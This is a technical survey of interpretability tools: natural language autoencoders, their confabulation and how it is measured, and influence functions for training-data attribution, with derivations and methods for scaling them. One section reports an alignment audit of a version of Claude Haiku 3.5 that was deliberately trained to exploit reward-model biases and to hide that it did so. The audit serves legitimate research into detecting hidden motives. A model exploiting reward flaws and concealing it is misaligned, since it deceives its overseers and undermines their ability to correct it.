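| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The two results are compatible, because a description can get the topic and style right while inventing the details. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the text gives the real name behind a stage name. The description correctly conveys that the text ends with someone's real name, but it contains three wrong names.

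Choosing among ten continuations may require little more than the topic, so Lek and colleagues also used pairs of similar texts that give opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A language model had to identify who lent the book using only an NLA's description of one of the texts. Without a description, the model gave the right answer a probability of 50%. Descriptions from the warm start raised this to roughly 60–67%, and those from late in training raised it to 68–82%. Training therefore did add some specific information to the descriptions, though most of their claims remain unreliable.

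The accuracy figures cover only claims about the text the model had read. Lek and colleagues left out claims about hidden computation, which nobody can check against the text. Users of an NLA usually care most about the omitted claims, and a high error rate on the checkable claims is a good reason to distrust the omitted ones too.

Findings differ on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims that stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that confabulation rose with reconstruction quality, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. However, their confabulation index also counts writing defects, such as repetition and unclear wording, and the share of bad claims itself rose more modestly. The studies used different target models and different models as judges, so both results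 could be right. Confabulation did not fall as reconstruction improved in either study, although one would expect it to if reconstruction depended on accurate claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest reading descriptions for their themes instead of trusting individual claims. In their tests, claims about themes were more often correct than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often correct than isolated ones. Removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking a single claim.

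Bazzani and Mossing addressed the problem more directly by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones during a short final stage of training. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate. Doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. They also found that more reinforcement learning can make descriptions less useful for some tasks, such as identifying the historical period of a book, even while reconstruction continues to improve.

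### What point reconstruction cannot reward

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training objective. The reconstructor must give a single best guess, so the verbaliser gets no reward for including information that doesn't improve that guess.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any of four unit vectors: $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. If the reconstructor outputs $(1,0)$ without any description, its squared error is 0, 4, 2 or 2, which averages 2. A correct description of "horizontal" leaves only the two opposite vectors $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The same output then has an error of 0 or 4, which still averages 2, so the description brings no extra reward even though it halves the possibilities.

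More generally, when activations and guesses both have length 1, the smallest possible average error for a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[h \mid z]\rVert.$$

It depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Anything else the description reveals about them goes unrewarded.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, for example, the word "horizontal" helps a lot because it rules out $(0,1)$. The verbaliser's reward sums this kind of benefit over many noise levels. In the four-vector example, the reward for "horizontal" is about $\log 2$ higher than for an uninformative description.

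In the retrained NLAs, Flow-NLA reduced confabulation without much change in usefulness:

| Target model | Right continuation: standard, Flow-NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims: standard, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.6%, 96.6% | 83.7%, 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.2%, 96.2% | 77.8%, 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 96.0%, 95.4% | 81.3%, 72.8% |

This is a clear improvement, but most claims are still wrong or unsupported. The four-vector example doesn't fully explain the improvement, because it shows how the standard reward can give no credit for true information, whereas confabulation means adding false information. Flow-NLA doesn't directly penalise false claims either, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward those that help predict the activation.

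### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Users can also form hypotheses from NLA descriptions and check them by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of that language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for training examples with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language, and they found some.

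A more systematic test of NLAs was an audit of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford research paper that listed 52 supposed biases of *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The developers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

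The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search tool for the training data. To succeed, it had to discover that the odd behaviours all came from the target exploiting the biases it had learned about. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports. The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE on generic text that contained none of the invented documents.

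Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors without training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found that the NLA's descriptions linked the behaviour to known reward-model biases.

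SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. This fits the earlier evidence that SAEs tend to lack features for concepts that are rare in their training text.

The NLA also helped auditors that could search all the training data. It made no difference when they could search only the pretraining documents, because they found the invented paper almost immediately by searching for "reward model". It also did not help them find significantly more of the individual odd behaviours.

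The NLA also had some advantages in the audit that it might not have in a real investigation. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models, though they often mentioned specific biases. The researchers extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought earlier rules had undervalued.

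The verbaliser also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information from the invented paper. Its mentions of reward-model biases may have come from those weights instead of the activation. This hardly matters for the audit, because the goal was to discover information that the target had also learned. But a description could be unfaithful by mentioning the biases when the target wasn't using them.

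In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen3-8B was better at identifying the native language of an essay's author from NLA descriptions than from the essay itself, for almost every wording of the question. The descriptions therefore revealed something that the model couldn't readily report when asked. But improving the NLA did little to help it detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They also cite a later study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs and several other methods that read activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

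## Influence functions: derivation and assumptions

Influence functions score every training example for its effect on a chosen output. This is more direct than the method Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to trace Claude's stray Russian answers to half-translated training data, where they had to guess what to search for.

Influence functions use a trained model to estimate how its output would change if one training example had been missing. *Leave-one-out retraining* measures this change directly by removing the example and training again, but it takes a full training run for each example. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted influence functions from robust statistics to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

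### From a change in weight to a formula

Suppose a network has parameters $\theta$, and training minimises $J(\theta)$, the average loss over $N$ examples. Koh and Liang give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the best parameters become

$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\ \bigl[J(\theta) + \epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\bigr].$$

Each example already has weight $1/N$ in the average, so $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes $z$. At a minimum the slope is zero:

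$$\nabla J(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the left side doesn't change as $\epsilon$ changes, and its derivative must also be zero. At $\epsilon = 0$ that gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*),$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the original parameters and $H$ is the Hessian of $J$ at $\theta^*$. Second derivatives appear because the condition for a minimum already contains a gradient, and the derivation differentiates it again.

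The output to explain, such as the prediction for one film review, is the *query* $q$. The chain rule turns the change in the parameters into a change in the query's loss. Multiplying by $-1/N$ gives the estimated effect of removing $z$:

$$L(q,\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\theta^*) \approx \frac1N\,\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

The score is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. Here a positive score means that removing $z$ would raise the query's loss, so $z$ helped. Sindlinger and colleagues use this convention. Koh and Liang instead report the effect of increasing $z$'s weight, which reverses the sign, so their helpful examples have negative scores. Readers need to know which convention a ranked list of influential examples uses to interpret it correctly.

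Without the Hessian, the score would only measure how similar the two gradients are. The Hessian accounts for how far the parameters can move before the other examples' losses rise. The same gradient can shift them much further in a nearly flat direction than in one where the loss curves steeply. Koh and Liang showed the difference with a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, even though many of them made the prediction worse.

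Nobody has to invert the full matrix. A program can find $v = H^{-1}\nabla L(q)$, called an *inverse-Hessian-vector product*, by repeating the update

$$v \leftarrow \nabla L(q) + (I - H)\,v,$$

which stops changing when $Hv = \nabla L(q)$. (It may first have to scale down the loss so that the updates converge.) Each update needs only the product of $H$ with a vector, which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. The program can then use $v$ to score every training example for that query. Language models need further shortcuts, such as Kronecker-factored or projected approximations of the Hessian.

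### The mean of four numbers

The formula is easy to check by hand on a model with one parameter. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model always predicts $\theta$, and the loss on a number $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. Removing the 10 gives a mean of 2, so the true change in $\theta$ is −2.

At $\theta = 4$, the gradient of the loss on the 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$. The second derivative of every loss is 1, so $H = 1$. The influence estimate is

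$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac14 \times \bigl(-1^{-1} \times (-6)\bigr) = -1.5.$$

The estimated change has the right direction but is too small, because the exact solution, $\theta_\epsilon = (4 + 10\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$, is a curve and the influence function uses its tangent at $\epsilon = 0$. The error shrinks as the dataset grows. For a mean, the estimate is always $(N-1)/N$ of the true change, which is 75% with four numbers and 99.9% with a thousand.

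*Damping* adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian. With $\lambda = 0.5$, we divide the 6 by 1.5 instead of 1, and the estimate becomes −1.0, half the true change. Neural networks usually need damping, though this example does not.

### The assumption of a true minimum

The derivation assumes that the gradient of the training loss is zero at the trained parameters, but developers usually stop training before that point to save computation or prevent overfitting. People apply the formula to the parameters they have anyway, which makes it unclear what the result should match.

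For example, suppose training on the four numbers starts at $\theta = 0$ and stops early at $\theta = 3$. Continuing without the 10 would take $\theta$ to 2, a change of −1. But continuing with all four numbers would take it to 4. The change of −1 therefore mixes the effect of removing the 10 with the effect of training for longer.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) had this problem in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* with ResNet-50, an image network with 25.5 million parameters. They removed single photographs from a training set of 1.2 million and continued training for two more passes through the data. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was below 0.15. But two more passes with every photograph included lowered the loss on one of their two test images by 0.679, so much of the change they measured may have had nothing to do with the removed photographs.

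### The assumption of a positive-definite Hessian

The Hessian must also be *positive definite*, which means that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Large networks usually have flat directions, in which the parameters can change without affecting the training loss. The formula divides by the curvature, so a flat direction means dividing by zero. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, the estimated effect there has the wrong sign.

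The usual repair has two parts. One replaces the Hessian with the *Gauss–Newton matrix*

$$G = \frac1N\sum_i J_i^\top H_{y,i}\,J_i,$$

where $J_i$ describes how the network's outputs on example $i$ change with the parameters, and $H_{y,i}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs. This matrix never has negative curvature for common losses such as cross-entropy. It leaves out the curvature of the network's own outputs. The other part is damping, which makes the flat directions invertible. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same combination, $G + \lambda I$.

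Damping shrinks the estimated effect most in flat directions, where the curvature is low. If the curvature in a direction is $h$, the formula now multiplies by $1/(h+\lambda)$ instead of $1/h$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the effect falls by a third where the curvature is 1 and by 98% where it is 0.01. An example that acts mainly through flat directions can therefore drop in the influence ranking.

The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on the loss. If the loss on the four numbers were $(\theta - x)^2$, without the factor of one half, the undamped estimate would still be −1.5, but damping of 0.5 would give −1.2 instead of −1.0.

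*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) shows that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$ for moving away from the trained parameters. With this penalty, the exact solution after removing the 10 is 2.8, a change of −1.2. The damped estimate of −1.0 is reasonably close to that change but far from the −2 that ordinary retraining gives.

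### The assumption of a small change

The formula extrapolates linearly from no change to the complete removal of an example. This is safest for one example among millions. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) studies a more accurate alternative, the *Newton step*, which uses the Hessian of the remaining examples. Removing the 10 removes a quarter of the curvature, so the estimate becomes $-1.5/0.75 = -2$, which is exact, as it is for any quadratic loss. However, each removal needs its own inverse Hessian, whereas the ordinary formula uses the same one throughout.

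In a deep network, the tangent approximation can be inaccurate even for a single example. Basu and colleagues trained small networks on a dataset of iris flowers, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. As they added layers, the curvature increased and the predicted parameter changes matched the actual ones less well, especially beyond five layers.

### The assumption of one retraining outcome

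The derivation also assumes that retraining has only one possible result. This is true for a strictly convex loss, which has only one minimum. Training a neural network can produce many different final parameters, depending on the random starting parameters and the order of the training data.

To keep the retrained network close to the original, researchers often continue from the trained parameters (a *warm start*) instead of training from scratch (a *cold start*). However, a warm start shows what the network would become if training continued without the example, rather than what it would have learned without it. Removing an example that mattered early in training might make little difference by then. Basu and colleagues found that warm and cold starts gave similar results in their check, but Bae and colleagues found that the difference between them was a major source of disagreement between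 retraining and influence estimates.

### How fragile the estimates are

Basu and colleagues tested networks of different sizes on handwritten digits. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest influence, removed them one at a time and retrained from a warm start. They then compared the predicted and actual effects by rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

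| Network | Test image with the highest loss | Test image with a median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Each figure comes from one test image and 40 training images, so the smaller differences are weak evidence, but the decline from the smallest network to the largest is hard to dismiss as noise.

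These networks used *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters that adds upward curvature to the loss. In a one-layer network for the iris data, removing weight decay lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51. But for VGG13 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation was higher without weight decay (0.73) than with it (0.63).

With the small digit network, the estimates were good for the most influential training images but much worse for those at the 30th percentile of influence.

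### The proximal Bregman response

Bae and colleagues agree that influence functions often predict retraining badly, but they argue that retraining is the wrong comparison. They divide the disagreement into five parts:

| Part | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Training from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters |
| Proximity gap | Continuing freely and continuing with the penalty that damping implies |
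| Non-convergence gap | Fitting the remaining data better and keeping the current predictions |
| Linearisation error | The exact solution and its tangent |
| Solver error | The exact inverse-Hessian-vector product and an approximate one |

In the four-number example with damping of 0.5, the proximity gap accounts for the difference between −2 and −1.2, the linearisation error accounts for the difference between −1.2 and −1.0, and the other parts are zero.

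They then define a target that leaves only the linearisation and solver errors. The *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF) starts from the parameters $\theta^s$ at which training stopped and finds

$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\frac1N L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

In plain terms, it makes the model worse on example $z$ while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. The middle term rewards a higher loss on $z$. The last term is the damping penalty. $D_i$ is a *Bregman divergence*, which measures how far the output on example $i$ has moved from its current value $y^s$:

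$$D_i = L_i(y) - L_i(y^s) - \nabla L_i(y^s)^\top(y - y^s).$$

For half the squared error, the Bregman divergence is $\tfrac12(y - y^s)^2$, which does not depend on the true label. Fitting the other examples better therefore does not reduce this term, which removes the effect of extra training. If training on the four numbers stops at 3, the PBRF with damping of 0.5 moves $\theta$ to 1.6, a change of −1.4, while the influence estimate is −1.17.

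*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the divergence and the penalty are both zero at $\theta^s$ and never negative. The current parameters are therefore a true minimum before $z$ loses any weight, even if training stopped early. The curvature of the divergence term at that point is exactly the Gauss–Newton matrix. For this reason, *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as an exact influence for the PBRF. That is correct for a tiny change in weight, but removing the whole example still involves an error, as seen in the difference between −1.4 and −1.17.

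Bae and colleagues tested this on several networks, removing 20 random training examples one at a time for each. For a simple network trained on digits, the rank correlation between influence estimates and changes in test loss was 0.01 for cold-start retraining, 0.35 for warm-start retraining and 0.99 for the PBRF. For ResNet-20, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. For LeNet, even the PBRF correlation was only 0.52. Across most networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller than the other parts. In a two-layer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

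Most randomly chosen examples have little effect, and noise in retraining can easily hide it, so the low correlations don't show that influence functions would miss an example with a large effect. The high correlations with the PBRF are good evidence that the formula approximates a well-defined quantity, at least for networks of this size.

Whether that is useful depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is enough for finding mislabelled examples, a task that doesn't require an exact prediction of retraining. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) relabelled 20% of the handwritten 9s in a training set as 4s. Using only the diagonal of the Hessian, they measured each training image's average influence on the test images that the network got wrong. At one threshold, this method flagged almost 90% of the false labels and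 only 0.4% of the correct ones. Mislabelled images also tend to have a high training loss, so a simpler method might find many of them too.

The PBRF is a poor substitute for retraining for finding out how a model would have behaved without certain data. For example, a publisher might ask whether a model could still summarise the publisher's articles if the developer had never trained it on them. The PBRF is poorly suited to this question because it holds the model's other predictions nearly fixed, including those that the articles may have helped to shape.

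### Randomness between training runs

Even a perfect prediction of leave-one-out retraining might be of limited use, because an example's influence can depend on when it appears in training. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small digit classifier twice, changing only the order of two training images. One of the images had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. A developer who deleted data based on one run might therefore get a different result in the next.

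Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, respond by treating each trained model as a random draw. They aim to predict how removing a training example changes the whole distribution of models. An example can affect this distribution without changing its average. In a small regression problem, they found an example whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

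Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset has a small effect, and the variation between training runs can be much larger. Suppose a removal raises the query's loss by 0.01 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. A low correlation with a few retrained models is therefore weak evidence against influence functions.

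They also derive the formula without assuming a convex loss. Their starting point is *unrolled differentiation*, which follows the effect of an example through every step of training. Let $r_t$ be the change in the parameters at step $t$ per unit of weight removed from $z$. For ordinary gradient descent with step size $\eta$,

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - \eta\,\bigl(H_t\,r_t - \nabla L(z,\theta_t)\bigr).$$

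If training settles at a minimum, $r_t$ stops changing when $H r = \nabla L(z)$, which is the influence formula again. For the four numbers, $r = -6$, and dividing by four gives −1.5. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this result that covers training on random batches and allows many minima and flat directions. Their result leaves out any effect along the flat directions, but that effect was tiny in their experiments. In a regression predicting the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions correlated at about 0.9 late in training.

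This is a better justification than the original derivation because it is closer to how people train networks. But it still requires training to run long enough to settle at a minimum, so it doesn't cover networks whose training stops well short of one.

Panda and colleagues instead define influence by how easily someone could tell from the model's behaviour on a test example whether it was trained on given data. They also point out that no single number suits every purpose. Suppose deleting one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest. The average gain is the same, but a developer who trains once would probably prefer the first deletion, while one who trains many times and keeps the best model should choose the second.

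Averaging over runs doesn't help if the model affects its own future training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that removing one example can then change which examples the model receives later. A calculation on the recorded data misses this effect.

### Groups of examples

If fifty documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so all fifty can get low influence scores even though the model learned the fact from them. This problem would remain even if the scores matched leave-one-out retraining perfectly.

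Adding a second 10 to the four numbers shows the same thing on a small scale. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10 is 5.2. Removing one 10 changes the mean by −1.2, and removing both changes it by −3.2, which is more than twice as much. The influence estimates are −0.96 for removing one and −1.92 for removing both, because the formula adds the individual estimates.

The totals can still be useful for ranking groups. Koh and colleagues trained logistic regressions on five datasets and formed 1,700 groups from each, with each group containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small, sometimes by a lot. They also constructed cases where the ranking fails, so the result depends on the data. The models were also convex, and influence functions work best on convex models.

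Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for how examples act together. If $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$ and $u_S$ is the sum of these vectors over a group $S$, the estimated change in the query's loss is

$$\frac1N\,\nabla L(q)^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_q\,u_S,$$

where $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query's loss. The new term is a sum over pairs of examples, and a pair contributes a positive amount if both examples move the model in similar ways.

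The correction can matter even when removing one example. In the original set of four numbers, suppose the query is 3, which has a loss of 0.5. The standard formula predicts that removing the 10 will lower this loss by 1.5, which is impossible because a squared error can't be negative. The extra term adds 1.125, so the predicted change becomes −0.375. The true change is zero, because the mean moves from 4 to 2 and both are equally far from 3. The remaining error arises because the formula underestimates how far the mean moves, which this correction doesn't address.

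The groups can be ranked by retraining the model without each one. Across six dataset-model combinations, including small neural networks, the corrected estimates matched this ranking better than the standard estimates did. Heo and colleagues also used the correction to choose fine-tuning examples for the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence did worse than choosing at random, probably because many of them were redundant. The corrected method penalised candidates that resembled earlier choices, and it did better than the other influence-based and similarity-based methods on five of seven tasks.

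## Influence functions on language models: approximations, cost and tests

A language model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, which would take up 98 exabytes at two bytes each. The influence formula also requires a gradient for every training example. Each gradient takes up 14 GB, so 5 million examples would require 70 petabytes. Compressing each gradient to 65,536 numbers would reduce gradient storage to about 0.66 terabytes.

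Researchers therefore have to approximate the Hessian with a matrix that a program can invert. They also have to either recompute the training gradients for each new set of queries or compress them enough to store.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The oldest approach avoids building the Hessian. Koh and Liang used an algorithm called LiSSA, which computes an inverse-Hessian-vector product by repeating an update, with a small random batch of training data at each step. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* notes that accurate results often take thousands of steps. LiSSA requires no assumptions about the Hessian's structure, so its errors come only from the random batches and from stopping early. But the whole computation must be repeated for each new query.

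Arnoldi iteration reduces computation by keeping only the directions in which the loss curves most. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested it on a language model with about 1.6 million parameters in its main layers. Arnoldi iteration gave poor estimates and took about 120 times as much computation per pair of examples as EK-FAC, explained below. The estimates were probably poor because the influence formula divides by the curvature, so the flatter directions that Arnoldi iteration drops can contribute most to the influence estimate.

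Most later methods replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which for language models equals

$$G = \mathbb{E}\bigl[g\,g^\top\bigr], \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \log p(\hat y),$$

where $\hat y$ is a token drawn from the model's own predictions instead of the training text. A program can therefore estimate it from ordinary gradients. In practice, then, the best-known method with a second-derivative mark in Madsen and colleagues' grid no longer computes any second derivatives. The matrix is still far too large to store, however.

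K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) shrinks it with two assumptions. The first is that different layers don't interact, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer. The second concerns the gradient for a layer's weights, which is the product $s\,a^\top$ of the layer's incoming activations $a$ and the gradient $s$ with respect to its outputs. K-FAC assumes that $a$ and $s$ are statistically independent, so that

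$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a\,a^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[s\,s^\top].$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of $A$ by the whole of $S$. To apply its inverse to a gradient $V$, arranged in the shape of the weight matrix, a program only has to compute $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the full block has $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 285 million. One pass over the training data is enough to estimate both, and every later query can reuse them.

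The independence assumption can distort the curvature. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and $a$ and $s$ are both 2 half the time and both 0 otherwise. The true curvature is the average of $a^2s^2$, which is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $s^2$ and gets $2 \times 2 = 4$. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) makes a second pass over the data to measure the average squared gradient along each of K-FAC's directions, which gives the correct 8 here. With many weights, EK-FAC still ignores correlations between those directions.

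The second pass seems to add little for language models. In tests on small GPT-2 models, Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked training sentences almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97. Analysing only the MLP layers, without attention, also saves work. In the tests that included Arnoldi iteration, this reduced EK-FAC's scoring time from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds but lowered its accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* describes this loss as not substantial, but it is large enough to matter if the ranking is close.

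Both methods still need the training gradients. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* handles many queries in one batch, so they share a single pass over the training data. This works well for a fixed list of queries but badly for an investigation in which each query depends on the previous answer. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, used EK-FAC to score 233,000 training examples for 487 queries on the smallest GPT-2 model. This took 20 hours, and a second batch would have required computing the gradients again.

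### Storing compressed gradients

Researchers compute the training gradients once and store a compressed version so that they can answer new queries quickly. A common method is to multiply each layer's gradient matrix on both sides by a random matrix of 1s and −1s. Sindlinger and colleagues used this method to reduce each weight matrix's gradient to 64 × 64 numbers. Random projections roughly preserve the dot products between gradients, so a program can score a training example from two short vectors. The shorter the vectors, the more fine differences between gradients the projection discards.

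TrackStar estimates the curvature as the average outer product of these compressed gradients. This needs only one pass over the training data, but it uses the actual next tokens instead of tokens drawn from the model's predictions, so the result can differ from the Gauss–Newton matrix. TrackStar also reduces the weight of directions that dominate the queries. If every query has the form "The capital of X is Y", this should help keep general text about capitals from filling the top of every list. Finally, it scales all gradients to the same length so that examples with unusually large gradients don't dominate.

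Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy the compression loses. Their main measure, the *linear datamodelling score* (LDS), is the rank correlation between the outputs of models retrained on many random subsets of the training data and the outputs predicted by summing influence scores. LoGRA, a projection method similar to TrackStar, scored 0.31 on GPT-2 with 575 GiB of stored gradients but 0.14 with 36 GiB. EK-FAC, which used uncompressed training gradients, scored 0.39.

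LoRIF starts with a larger projection, then compresses each layer's projected gradient further by storing it as a product of two thin matrices, $u\,v^\top$. In the most compressed version, $u$ and $v$ are single columns, so a 64 × 64 gradient takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. LoRIF also keeps only the directions of strongest curvature. When it applies the inverse curvature matrix, it multiplies by $1/(\sigma_j^2 + \lambda)$ in each direction $j$ that it keeps, where $\sigma_j^2$ is the curvature in that direction and $\lambda$ is the damping. It multiplies by $1/\lambda$ in all the other directions, as if their curvature were zero.

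LoRIF scored 0.207 with 17 GiB of storage, close to the 0.214 that LoGRA reached with 144 GiB. Lower storage use also made it practical to analyse Apertus-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, using 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The smallest index took up 334 GiB and answered 1,000 queries in under four minutes, but building it still required computing a gradient for every example.

Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, reduce storage further, to one bit per number. They use EK-FAC to choose a set of directions and adjust the gradients for curvature, then use principal component analysis to find the combinations of those directions that preserve the most information. They store only the sign of the gradient's coordinate along each combination, plus one average size per weight matrix. For example,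 the coordinates (0.9, −1.1, 1.0) become the signs (+, −, +) and the size 1.0. Against a query of (2, 1, 0), the exact score is 0.7 and the one-bit score is 1.0. With thousands of coordinates, many of these errors cancel out.

For a model with 32 billion parameters, the method reduced each gradient from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB and took a quarter of a second per example on one GPU. Five million examples would take up about 580 GB and need roughly 340 GPU-hours, not counting the EK-FAC statistics and other shared data. On GPT-2, the method achieved a higher LDS with 96 KB per example than LoRIF, LoGRA and another compression method did with 1,536 KB.

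Retraining the larger models would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues measured only how closely the rankings for those models matched EK-FAC's. This is a reasonable substitute because, on GPT-2, settings that matched EK-FAC more closely also tended to predict the results of retraining better. But this comparison can't detect errors that EK-FAC itself makes on large models.

| Method | Passes over the training data before the first query | Work for new queries |
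|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | None | Thousands of steps per query, then a gradient for every training example |
| K-FAC | One | A gradient for every training example, shared by a batch of queries |
| EK-FAC | Two | The same as K-FAC |
| TrackStar | One | Dot products with stored gradients |
| LoRIF | One | Dot products with stored gradients, after expanding them |
| One-bit storage | Two for EK-FAC and at least one more | Dot products with stored signs |

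### Methods that avoid the Hessian

TracIn adds up what each training step did to the query. A step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\,\nabla L(z)$, which lowers the query's loss by about $\eta\,\nabla L(q)^\top \nabla L(z)$. The score is the sum over all the steps that used $z$:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{t\,:\,z_t = z} \eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^\top\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

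TracIn requires parameters from earlier in training, so in practice people use whatever checkpoints the developer saved. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each checkpoint takes 14 GB and needs its own set of training gradients, so using ten checkpoints takes about ten times as much computation as using one. Outsiders usually can't use it if the developer released only the final model.

The earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why checkpoints matter, because training on the same number can lower a query's loss early in training and raise it at the end. Suppose the query is 3 and training begins at $\theta = 0$. A step of size 0.1 on the 10 moves $\theta$ to 1 and lowers the query's loss by 2.5. TracIn estimates this decrease as $0.1 \times (-3) \times (-10) = 3$. At the final value, $\theta = 4$, a step of the same size on the 10 would score −0.6 because it moves the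 prediction away from 3.

*Gradient similarity* uses only the final parameters, so it would count only the harm. It compares the query's gradient directly with each training gradient, which is equivalent to replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. It needs no checkpoints and no pass to estimate curvature, so it uses the fewest computing resources of the gradient methods. But a few steep directions shared by many examples can dominate the comparison.

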